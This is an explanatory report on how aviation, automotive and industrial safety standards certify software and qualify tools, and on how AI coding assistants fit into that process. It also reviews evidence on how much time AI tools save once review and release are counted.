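# Rapid AI adoption and oversight in safety-critical software development

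## What safety-critical software is and how it gets approved

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Examples include the program in an aircraft's flight control computer that turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, the code that determines whether a car's airbag fires, and the code that sets how fast a hospital infusion pump delivers a drug. Railway signalling and the protection systems of nuclear plants also use safety-critical software. In all these fields, the maker has to show that the software is safe enough before the product goes into use.

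AI tools can now write program code faster than people can check it. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide where to restrict these tools and where to use them for their speed. That decision depends on what the checks are for, so it helps to know how approval works without AI. Civil aviation is a good example because it defines its checks in unusual detail.

### Who approves what

An airliner design needs a type certificate, which an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues once the design meets its airworthiness rules. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that authorities assess the software mainly using DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in December 2011. DO-178C is not strictly compulsory. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development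 Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets applicants propose another route if they can show an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves that route for the product.

DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, which are short statements such as "High-level requirements are verifiable". The applicant must provide evidence for each objective but chooses how to meet it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a division of labour in which the vendor generates the evidence and the evaluators check it. So most of the checking takes place inside the company seeking approval.

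### One requirement, from hazard to test

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an electronic controller sets the fuel flow to a small aircraft's piston engine and reads the engine's speed from a sensor on the shaft.

Aviation practice requires a hazard analysis before development starts, according to a technical briefing by LDRA, a maker of verification tools. Engineers ask what would happen if the reading were wrong. A broken wire, for example, might produce a reading of 0 rpm or 40,000 rpm. The controller would then supply far too much fuel or far too little, and the engine could lose power just after take-off. The severity of the outcome determines the software's level. If the assessors classify the loss of power as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", the controller's software is Level B.

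The analysis yields a system requirement: a faulty speed signal must not disturb the fuel flow. Four steps then lead to a working program, and *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) lists them as requirements, design, coding and integration, the last of which loads the compiled program onto the real hardware. For the speed signal, the first three might produce this:

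- High-level requirement: the software shall reject any engine speed reading outside 800 to 6,000 rpm and keep the last accepted reading.
- Low-level requirement: on each cycle, compare `rpm` with 800 and 6000; if it is lower or higher, replace it with `last_good`.
- Code: `if (rpm < 800 || rpm > 6000) rpm = last_good;` (the two bars mean "or").

People check the result of every step for quality and for consistency with the previous step. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces the seven checks that DO-178C has for high-level requirements. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, trace back to the system requirements, and use accurate algorithms.

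Even a one-sentence requirement about engine speed can raise problems in review. The wording could make clearer whether a reading of exactly 6,000 passes. If the requirement were instead to "reject implausible readings", it would fail the check on verifiability, because no test could settle what counts as implausible. If the target computer stored the speed in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, reviewers should catch the problem when they check the requirement against the hardware.

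Testers then work from the requirements, feeding in 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001, followed by abnormal inputs such as no signal. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, presents the whole sequence as a chain of claims: the high-level requirements are valid, the low-level requirements match them, the source code complies with the low-level requirements and has no run-time errors, and the compiled code passes tests based on both sets of requirements.

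Every step in that chain includes traceability, which is a record linking each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. An engineer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that no code implements or no test exercises, and backwards to find code that isn't linked to any requirement. If the engine maker later raises the limit to 6,200 rpm, the team can follow the links to the one line and the handful of tests that have to change.

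### Verification, validation and independence

All the checks so far are verification, which compares an output with its requirements and standards. Validation checks whether the requirements describe what the aircraft needs. The speed rule fails this check, even though the code implements it correctly and passes the tests. A starter motor turns a piston engine at only a few hundred rpm, so the software discards every true reading during a start because it is below 800. The engine may then fail to start on the ground, which is a nuisance, but it may also fail to restart after a shutdown in flight.

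Holloway and Graydon (2018) make the same point about DO-178C as a whole in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so a team that follows its guidance faithfully may correctly implement bad requirements. In aviation, correct software can be treated as safe only because a separate safety process supplies the requirements and reviews any that the software team adds. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve communities whose developers write their own requirements.

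Independence means that whoever or whatever checks a piece of work did not produce it. Its purpose is to keep a single misreading from entering both the design and its verification, according to the summary of the standard's companion document in LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. Suppose a sensor sends two pulses per revolution, but the programmer counts each pulse as a full revolution. If she also writes the test, it will contain the same mistake and the code will pass. If a colleague writes the test from the requirement, it will simulate two pulses for each revolution and the code will fail.

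Where independence is required, someone other than the programmer must write the tests of the low-level requirements. The rule is looser for tests of high-level requirements, since more people usually help write those. The second person can work for the same company and even report to the same manager. According to LDRA, which sells such tools, a tool may also replace the second person if its check is equivalent.

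### Integrity levels

Makers don't apply all of this to every program. How much evidence they must produce depends on the program's integrity level, a grade based on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation calls this the design assurance level, or DAL. The counts below come from Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*. The coverage rules come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), which gives the same totals for Levels A to D.

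| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independence | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much higher crew workload, discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
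| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 | No coverage rule |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No coverage rule |

Sources differ on the figures in the independence column. Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, which is three more than the table at every level. Holloway and Graydon's list supports the lower figures, at least for Level B. It names thirteen objectives that gain independence at that level, which added to the five at Level C make eighteen. Rapita Systems may be including DO-178C's three objectives on liaison with the authority, which stay the same from Level D to Level A, but this is a guess.

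Going from level D to C adds 36 objectives, many of them about writing down a detailed design and checking it. Going from C to B adds only seven, but requires a separate checker for thirteen more checks. Going from B to A adds two objectives and requires a separate checker for another twelve checks. Holloway and Graydon conclude that everything separating A from B concerns confidence in the evidence. At the top levels, then, most of the extra rigour comes from having other people check the work, and a large volume of quickly written code uses up their time.

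Coverage requirements also get stricter as the level rises, as the line of code above shows. A single test with a reading of 700 runs the whole line, which satisfies the statement rule of Level C. Level B needs a second test, say 3,000, so that the decision also comes out false. Neither reading is above the upper limit, so both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed 60000 for 6000. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own (engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage), so a tester must also try a reading such as 7,000. The tester's 6,001 should already have caught the error, but the coverage requirement guards against a tester forgetting that test.

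Other industries have their own scales, and the letters do not line up:

- Cars: ISO 26262 grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. D is the strictest.
- Industrial equipment: IEC 61508 runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and ties each level to a target rate of dangerous failures. SIL 4 is the strictest.
- Medical devices: IEC 62304 puts software in Class A if no injury is possible, Class B if an injury could occur but not a serious one, and Class C if a failure could cause serious injury or death.

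Level A covers aircraft software whose failure would be most dangerous, while Class A covers medical software whose failure would be least dangerous. Under either labeling scheme, more dangerous software generally needs more evidence. ISO 26262 reserves its strongest recommendation of condition-by-condition coverage for ASIL D, its highest level, and IEC 62304 requires a detailed design of each software unit only in Class C, its highest class.

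Holloway and Graydon point out that if assessors assign Level D to software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, critical errors are more likely to enter the software and go unnoticed. Assigning a stricter level than necessary wastes money. Developers have to justify even a Level E classification to the authority, according to Umer. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* places passenger entertainment at this level.

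### The safety case, and why process counts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 write one explicitly. DO-178C instead requires developers to meet objectives and supply data, but Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument that its text implies, and their version is a good guide to what an approval is based on.

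The main argument is that, given a sound safety process outside the software team, the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This is because the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements, and the compiled code satisfies those high-level requirements. The test results at 799 and 6,001 rpm are part of the evidence for this argument.

The accompanying argument, which Holloway and Graydon call a confidence argument, is about whether anyone should believe that evidence. At Level D it covers planning, checks on the verification itself, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority. Configuration management matters because if nobody controls versions, the team may test one build and install another, and a change of compiler version can alter the program even when the source stays the same. Without problem reporting,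 the team can lose track of a fault that someone has already noticed.

Authorities consider how people built and checked the software as well as the finished product, partly because no one can test the product for long enough before approval. Rapita Systems lists a failure rate of at most one in a billion for catastrophic failures. Aviation counts that rate per flight hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

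That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify each individual check. Holloway and Graydon looked for reasons why a given set of objectives is enough at a given level, and mostly found none in DO-178C or its companion document. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on why, and less still on which levels each should apply to. Anyone who wants to drop or automate a check therefore can't look up its value and has to make the case for a specific product. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon see some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

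### What AI tools do in this work

By late 2026 AI tools can take part in nearly every step of the engine example. A coding assistant proposes code that a person accepts, edits or rejects. It may complete a half-typed line or write a whole function from a request such as "reject speed readings outside 800 to 6,000 rpm". The same models write tests and comment on code written by people or other models. A coding agent plans and carries out a series of tasks with tools, including running commands. Given the high-level requirement and access to the project's files, an agent can draft the low-level requirement, write the code and the tests, run them, read the failures and try again, with no person involved between the steps.

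The risk of using AI in such a project depends on the role the tool plays.

AI can introduce a fault when it produces an artefact such as a requirement, a function or a test, but later checks can still catch that fault before it reaches the aircraft. If reviewers and testers work as they did before, a faulty line of code from a model goes through the same checks as one from a programmer. The biggest change is then the number of lines they have to check.

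AI that checks an artefact can miss a fault but does not introduce one. This role may be more awkward than producing the artefact, because the record will show a completed review and people at later stages may be less careful as a result. If the remaining checks also miss the fault, it reaches the system in use and is called an escaped fault. The aviation rules for qualifying tools already distinguish tools that can insert an error from tools that can only fail to detect one.

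When AI acts on a running system, there may be no later check. If an agent changes a setting on a power plant's control server or sends an update to cars on the road, the effect is immediate, and a person may not be able to undo it.

Roles can also merge when one agent writes both the speed check and its test. A misreading of "rpm" can then pass into both, which is the error that independence is meant to prevent. Using two separate sessions of the same model may not help much, since both could misread the term in the same way. The independence rule was written with people in mind, and it would take experiments to find out how far two sessions share such errors.

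### The trade-off

An organisation that adopts AI tools early can bring a product to market sooner, spend fewer engineering hours on it and learn to use the tools before its rivals do. Faster development also has a safety benefit, because a known fault in an infusion pump continues to do harm until it is corrected.

Development can also get faster without cutting checks. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in short repeated cycles and one in the traditional sequence. The project run in short cycles used 76% less effort per requirement and had less than half the defect density, while meeting the Level A objectives. Its verification effort rose, however, because the team had to repeat checks in each cycle. These were only two projects, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

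The danger is that companies will take the cheaper option of producing more code while checking the same amount or less. Most reviews would have found no serious fault, so a company can skip many before anything goes wrong, and meanwhile its schedule looks good. If a serious fault reaches the released product, the company may face a recall, a grounded fleet, lawsuits and a much harder next approval.

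The engine maker benefits from the months it saved, but the people in the aircraft bear the worst of the risk if an engine won't restart. They cannot read the safety case, they had no say in whether a second engineer looked at the speed check, and a recall cannot help anyone who has already died.

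## How the standards treat an AI tool that writes or checks code

Engineers relied on tools long before language models existed. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, a static analyser searches code for errors without running it, and a coverage tool records which lines the tests have run. Any of these tools can be wrong. A compiler that mistranslates a line makes the program faulty even though the source is correct, and a coverage tool that overcounts hides gaps in the tests. The safety standards therefore have rules on when a team may rely on a tool and what evidence that requires. The rules were not written with language models in mind, but they cover any software tool, including a coding assistant or agent.

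Tool qualification means showing that a development tool can be trusted enough to skip or reduce checks on its output. DO-178C requires it only when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates something the standard requires and its output does not get the verification the standard prescribes. A team that checks all of the output does not have to give the authority any evidence about the tool. This is why many aviation projects use an unqualified compiler. They test the compiled program on the target computer, which would expose a bad translation.

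### Criteria and levels in aviation

DO-178C determines whether a tool needs to be qualified and how strict the qualification must be. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify it. EASA accepts both in AMC 20-115D and notes that DO-330 has its own complete set of objectives, activities and data. At the strictest grade, qualifying a tool is similar to getting a second piece of safety-critical software approved.

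The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5. It depends on the harm the tool could do and on the level of the software.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: automates a check, so it could miss an error, and the team also uses the result to cut some other check or development step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
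| Criterion 3: automates a check, so it could miss an error, but the team cuts nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-1, the applicant needs evidence of how the tool's makers specified, designed, coded and tested it. For TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to state what the tool must do in use and show that it does so, without needing to know how it works inside.

DO-178B, published in 1992, had one category for development tools and one for verification tools. DO-178C added Criterion 2, apparently because the committee saw that a checking tool becomes more dangerous when people cite its results as a reason to stop checking something else. People may be tempted to use an AI reviewer the same way. Under EASA's conversion rules, a team must requalify an older verification tool if the new scheme puts it at TQL-4.

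### One language model, three uses

Flight control computers typically run Level A software, as Umer notes. Suppose one function in such a computer limits the movement of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. Above 300 knots, the software must not move it more than 10 degrees either way. The team is considering three uses for a single language model.

The model could draft the function while people verify all of it. A second engineer reads the code against the low-level requirements and the coding standard. Testers try 300 and 301 knots with commands of 9, 10 and 11 degrees in both directions, and a coverage analysis confirms that each condition can change the outcome. The model may well introduce an error, but it needs no qualification, even at Level A, because the team still performs every check. If the schedule slips and a manager cancels the code review because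 the model's recent work has been clean, unreviewed output goes into the aircraft and the model would have to meet TQL-1.

The model could instead draft the tests. DO-178C requires test procedures to be correct and to cover the requirements, so an engineer has to compare each input and expected result with the requirement and look for missing cases. The search for missing cases is easier to neglect. If the model proposes tests at 200 and 400 knots, both may be correct, and a reviewer who checks only those tests won't notice that nothing tests the boundary at 300. If an engineer fully reviews the tests, the model again needs no qualification. If the team runs them unread, the model has automated a verification step and could let an error through, so it must be qualified at TQL-5. If the team also uses the passed tests to justify skipping the code review, the required level rises to TQL-4.

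In the last case, the model replaces the human reviewer. It compares the code with the low-level requirements and either lists discrepancies or reports that there are none. An engineer can check a listed discrepancy in minutes, but to check a report of none she would have to review the code herself, which is the work the team wanted to save. The team therefore relies on the report unverified, and the model needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the team also cuts back the testing. If a person still does the whole review and treats the model's comments as an extra, the model needs no qualification.

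An AI reviewer at Level A needs only the lightest grade of qualification because tests can still catch an error it misses, whereas a tool that generates unreviewed code can introduce errors itself. Even that grade is hard to reach, because the applicant must state which errors the model will find and then show that it finds them.

### Cars and industrial equipment

For cars, ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by a different calculation. Under Part 8, the team first rates the tool's impact. A tool is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor fail to detect one there, and TI2 otherwise. The team then rates its confidence that something will prevent or detect the tool's errors. High confidence gives TD1. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, medium confidence gives TD2, and all other cases are TD3.

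The two ratings combine to give a tool confidence level, or TCL. Any tool with TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if its detection rating is TD2 and TCL3 if it is TD3, and both levels require qualification. The standard lists four methods: citing a record of past use, evaluating how the maker developed the tool, validating the tool by testing it, and using a tool that its maker developed to a safety standard. For ASIL D, the standard recommends the last two more strongly.

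If a model drafts airbag code that people then verify in full, the tool is rated TI2 and TD1, which makes it TCL1. If the model replaces the reviewer, the rating depends on how many of the errors the model misses the team expects its tests to catch. The people who make that judgement save money by being optimistic. LHP, an engineering consultancy, applies the same clause to the whole AI workflow. It also wants a record of the model and the prompt, and would not accept even a correct artefact from an undated session with no such record.

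For industrial equipment, IEC 61508 puts tools in three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that the standard counts as contributing to the executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification and may fail to reveal a defect. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. The class depends on the tool alone, so a team can't lower it by pointing to later checks. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. Without it, the team must have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults cause.

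On a plain reading, a language model that drafts code for a chemical plant's shutdown system is a class T3 tool, however carefully people check the result. Aviation standards would not require the tool to be qualified in the same situation. A team could argue that an assistant is only an elaborate text editor, since a person accepts every line. That seems fair when the assistant completes a half-typed line, but much less so when an agent writes 400 lines, and the class definitions don't set a boundary between the two.

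### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Even ordinary tools are difficult to qualify. LLVM is a widely used open-source collection of compiler components. Slides on its use in cars (LLVM, 2025) list its size, constant changes, many configurations and lack of structured evidence about quality as obstacles. Many vendors have still qualified compilers based on it, each privately and at considerable expense. A language model has the same obstacles, plus others that more spending may not remove.

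An AI tool can produce different code for the same request on different days, so a successful trial is weaker evidence about the next use than it would be for a compiler. Engineers can reduce the randomness through settings, but a small change in the wording of a requirement may still change the program. DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

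The provider of an online AI tool can update the underlying model without notice and keep the same name. EASA's guidance lists a new tool version among the changes whose effects a team should analyse, which the team can't do if it doesn't know about the change. A company can avoid this problem by running a model on its own computers and freezing the version, but it then has to give up later improvements or repeat the qualification for each one.

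The lack of a specification is a more serious problem. Testers can check a compiler against the definition of the programming language, which determines what each statement means. No comparable document defines the right program for every requirement written in English. "Produces correct code" is not a testable requirement, because most of the reviewer's job is deciding what counts as correct. A team could specify a narrower task, such as finding every variable that a program reads before setting it, but conventional static analysers already do that and are easier to qualify.

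A record of past use does little to help qualify a language model under ISO 26262. The standard gives credit for past use only if the record concerns the same tool in comparable conditions and the users logged malfunctions systematically. Providers replace language models within months, and there is little reason to assume that one model's record applies to its successor. Compiler makers also publish lists of known bugs so that engineers can avoid the affected features, but a language model's errors can't be reduced to such a list.

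A qualified code generator has none of these four problems to the same degree. An engineer draws the elevator limiter as a diagram with a speed input, a comparison and a limit, and the generator translates the diagram into C. MISRA (2025), a consortium that writes coding guidelines for critical systems, compares this process to compilation. The diagram follows the rules of a modelling language, so its meaning is largely settled before any code exists. ISO 26262 lets engineers test the diagram, then requires them to run the same tests on both the diagram and the generated code and compare the results. A language model usually starts from prose, which engineers can't execute to compare with the code.

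A team could also save effort by using a language model in ways that don't require qualifying it. The model could draft the diagram, which the team would review and pass to a qualified generator. The model could even write a small checking tool, which the team could then qualify because its behaviour is fixed and testable.

### MISRA's position on AI-generated code

MISRA's rules for C limit the language to constructs whose behaviour engineers can predict, but they have long been more lenient towards code from generators. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, a director at the toolmaker Perforce describes such code as machine output that no person ever reads or modifies. Rules against names that differ only in look-alike characters, such as the letter O and the digit 0, are unnecessary for such code because they exist to protect readers.

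In *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, Rozenau (2025) reports that MISRA does not extend this leniency to language-model code and holds it to the same standards as human-written code, because a language model lacks the deterministic guarantees of a generator. He also reports that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory. Rozenau writes for Parasoft, which sells testing tools and benefits from that conclusion. MISRA's own January 2025 introduction to its code-generation guidelines does not mention language models.

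MISRA supports the distinction between automatic code generators and language models by defining a generator as a tool that translates a model from a modelling language into a target language. A system working from an English request falls outside that definition. This definition is safer than one based on whether anyone reads the code, which would let a team claim the lenient treatment for an agent's code because no one had looked at it. Applying the rules for human-written code to language-model code is a sensible default. How much work this adds in practice depends on how often the models break those rules. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) examined this for MISRA C++.

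### Slotosch's toolchain

If qualifying a language model is impractical, a company might check its output with tools that are easier to trust. Slotosch (2025) proposes this for cars in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. AI tools would design the software architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews. Slotosch classifies each tool under ISO 26262 and adds conventional measures, including static analysis and code coverage, to validate their output. The process would need minimal human intervention. The design is modular, so a company could use different models for different stages.

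Under ISO 26262, the AI tools need no qualification if the conventional tools provide enough error detection. This should work well for some faults. For example, a static analyser's result for a possible division by zero doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

However, static analysis and coverage cannot establish what a requirement means. Suppose the elevator command arrives in radians and the language model treats it as degrees. The code then limits the command to 10 radians (about 573 degrees) instead of 10 degrees, so the limit never takes effect. If the model makes the same mistake in the tests, it will feed in 9, 10 and 11 and the tests will pass. Coverage can reach 100%, the static analyser may find no broken rule, and a review by the same model could repeat the misreading. The plan therefore depends heavily on where in the process the few remaining people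 work. One engineer checking units and expected results would probably be more useful than several approving finished reports.

Slotosch acknowledges that the concept is mainly theoretical and lacks practical experience, and he presents it as a challenge for AI in safety-critical work rather than a breakthrough. He also has a commercial interest, since Validas, which sells help with compliance, identifies him in its *Safety Basics* as a co-founder and executive board member. A trial that planted known errors and counted how many went undetected would show whether the detection ratings are justified.

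### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most official documents on "AI in aviation" or "AI in vehicles" cover AI models that run inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. These documents may not apply to an assistant that helps write conventional code.

The clearest statement on development tools comes from EASA (2026), in a discussion paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur. An AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is DO-178C's rule in more general terms. The paper is not binding, and the word "may" lets EASA decide otherwise in a particular case.

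EASA's larger projects mostly concern products and operations. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on the third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds advanced automation with little or no human presence (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "AI-based tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, and the agency held a workshop on trustworthy AI tools in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). According to 120magl's *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, a second-hand summary, the November proposal excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks. If that is accurate, such tools have no route to approval under the proposal, but they aren't banned.

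In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats language models for software development, testing and traceability as a high research priority. It suggests they might do this work with more assurance than people do by hand, but warns that they can invent material or fail to meet some criteria. The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for late 2024, in which the FAA would tell applicants to disclose early any plan to use AI in their systems or in preparing documents, and would list considerations for AI used in developing airborne systems. The FAA's notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applies only to the agency's own employees and contractors.

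On aircraft design more broadly, *BWB and AI*, a commentary by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, finds no FAA rule or advisory circular for designs made with AI. It expects the FAA to hold the resulting design data to existing requirements. Civil aviation therefore appears to have no binding rule specific to language models as development tools, so DO-178C and DO-330 apply instead.

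ISO and IEC have come closest to a text dedicated to AI tools. Their technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) includes in its scope the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, extends the wording to "design, develop and verify". ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety applications, describes TS 22440 as a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix could give car and industrial companies their first standard method for doing this. Two similar-sounding documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, deal with AI inside products. Ansys dates the first to December 2024, and ELISA lists the second for publication at the end of 2026.

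For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on AI functions in devices. It also has a general requirement that makers validate the software they use in their quality systems for its intended purpose. That requirement could extend to a coding assistant, but it doesn't settle how an FDA reviewer would treat code from a language model, so a device maker would do well to ask the agency before relying on such a tool.

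### Whether the standards are obsolete

IEC 61508's tool classes date from 2010, DO-178C and DO-330 from 2011, and the current edition of ISO 26262 from 2018. A critic can reasonably argue that the committees behind them had in mind compilers, test tools and programmers who wrote at human speed. Defenders reply that compliance depends on evidence about the software, not on who wrote it. Since DO-178C lets the applicant choose the method, a correct, traceable and fully verified elevator limiter meets the same objectives whether an engineer or a language model drafted it.

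The reply seems right about drafting. Each use of the model in the Level A example had a definite answer under the standards, and EASA extended the rule to AI in 2026 without needing a new principle.

This reasoning is less convincing for tools that check code. No one qualifies human reviewers by measuring how many planted errors they find, so a model might outperform them and still fail to qualify. The double standard is partly defensible, because different people tend to overlook different things, while a flaw in one model can recur in every project that uses it. But the FAA acknowledges that manual work is vulnerable to human error, and refusing to compare models with human reviewers could make aircraft less safe. Under the alternative route that EASA allows, an applicant could plant errors in real code and compare what the model and the usual reviewers find.

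Whether a model needs qualification depends on whether people have fully checked its output, but a signed review record looks much the same after ten minutes of skimming as after two hours of careful reading. The review also matters more than it did when a colleague wrote the code and could explain why each line was there, because the reviewer of a language model's code may be the first person to think about it. DO-178C has no objective that measures how well the reviewer checked the code.

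## How much time AI tools save when checking is counted

A two-hour review of code that a language model wrote in a minute is good for safety, but it uses up much of the time the model saved. Makers of safety-critical software therefore need to know how much time AI tools save once checking is included. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary software, where the checks are lighter.

### Trials that timed programmers

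In the most reliable studies, researchers decide at random when programmers may use AI. If programmers choose for themselves, those who use the tools may already be faster or keener than the rest.

Early trials found large savings on tasks set by the researchers. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reported that when programmers were asked to write a small web server as quickly as possible, those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, finished about 56% faster than those without it. In a trial of 96 Google engineers doing a more complex task, AI assistance cut the time by about 21%, according to *The Fast and Spurious* (Paradis et al., 2025).

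In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 developers on their own work. The developers had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, and they supplied 246 real tasks averaging two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. The AI tools dated from early 2025 and were mainly the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

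Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reading output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The recorded hours included corrections made after a colleague's review but not the time the colleague spent reviewing, so even this trial didn't count all the checking.

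The 19% figure is now mostly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero.

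METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

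METR calls the data very weak evidence of how large any speed-up is, and is changing the experiment's design. One option is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay. Another is to assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but might make it even harder to recruit for the group without AI.

People who estimate their own gains give much higher figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 57 developers at a technology company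 reported a gain of at least 25%. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries and found that most had no objective measure of productivity against which to check such impressions. Self-reports deserve little weight in a decision about safety-critical work, because developers in one trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

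### From code written to software released

Timing a task doesn't show whether the finished product arrives sooner. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

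Developers on GitHub save their changes in bundles called commits. They group commits into a pull request, which asks colleagues to review and accept the work, and from time to time they publish a numbered release. With autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, the estimated output rose to:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
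| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases themselves.

App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or users don't have the time to find them.

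This was not a randomised trial, so the effect could be inflated if people adopt a tool just as they are getting busier. To test for this, the researchers looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of about 23% in commits. Busyness could therefore explain part of the effect, but hardly all of it. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. I would not expect the two estimates to match, since one study follows adopters and the other uses a classifier to detect AI-written code, but the gap is a reason not to treat either as precise.

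Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by the human work that each stage adds. If G is the factor by which output rises at one stage, their fitted model gives the factor at the next stage as:

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula, applied once for each of the five later stages, predicts 1.09 times as many releases, close to the 1.10 the researchers observed. Even with unlimited code, the prediction would still be about 1.09, because people would have no more time than before to assemble, review and publish it. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and it holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Agents have already exceeded its predictions for several stages, apparently because they also help with commits and pull requests.

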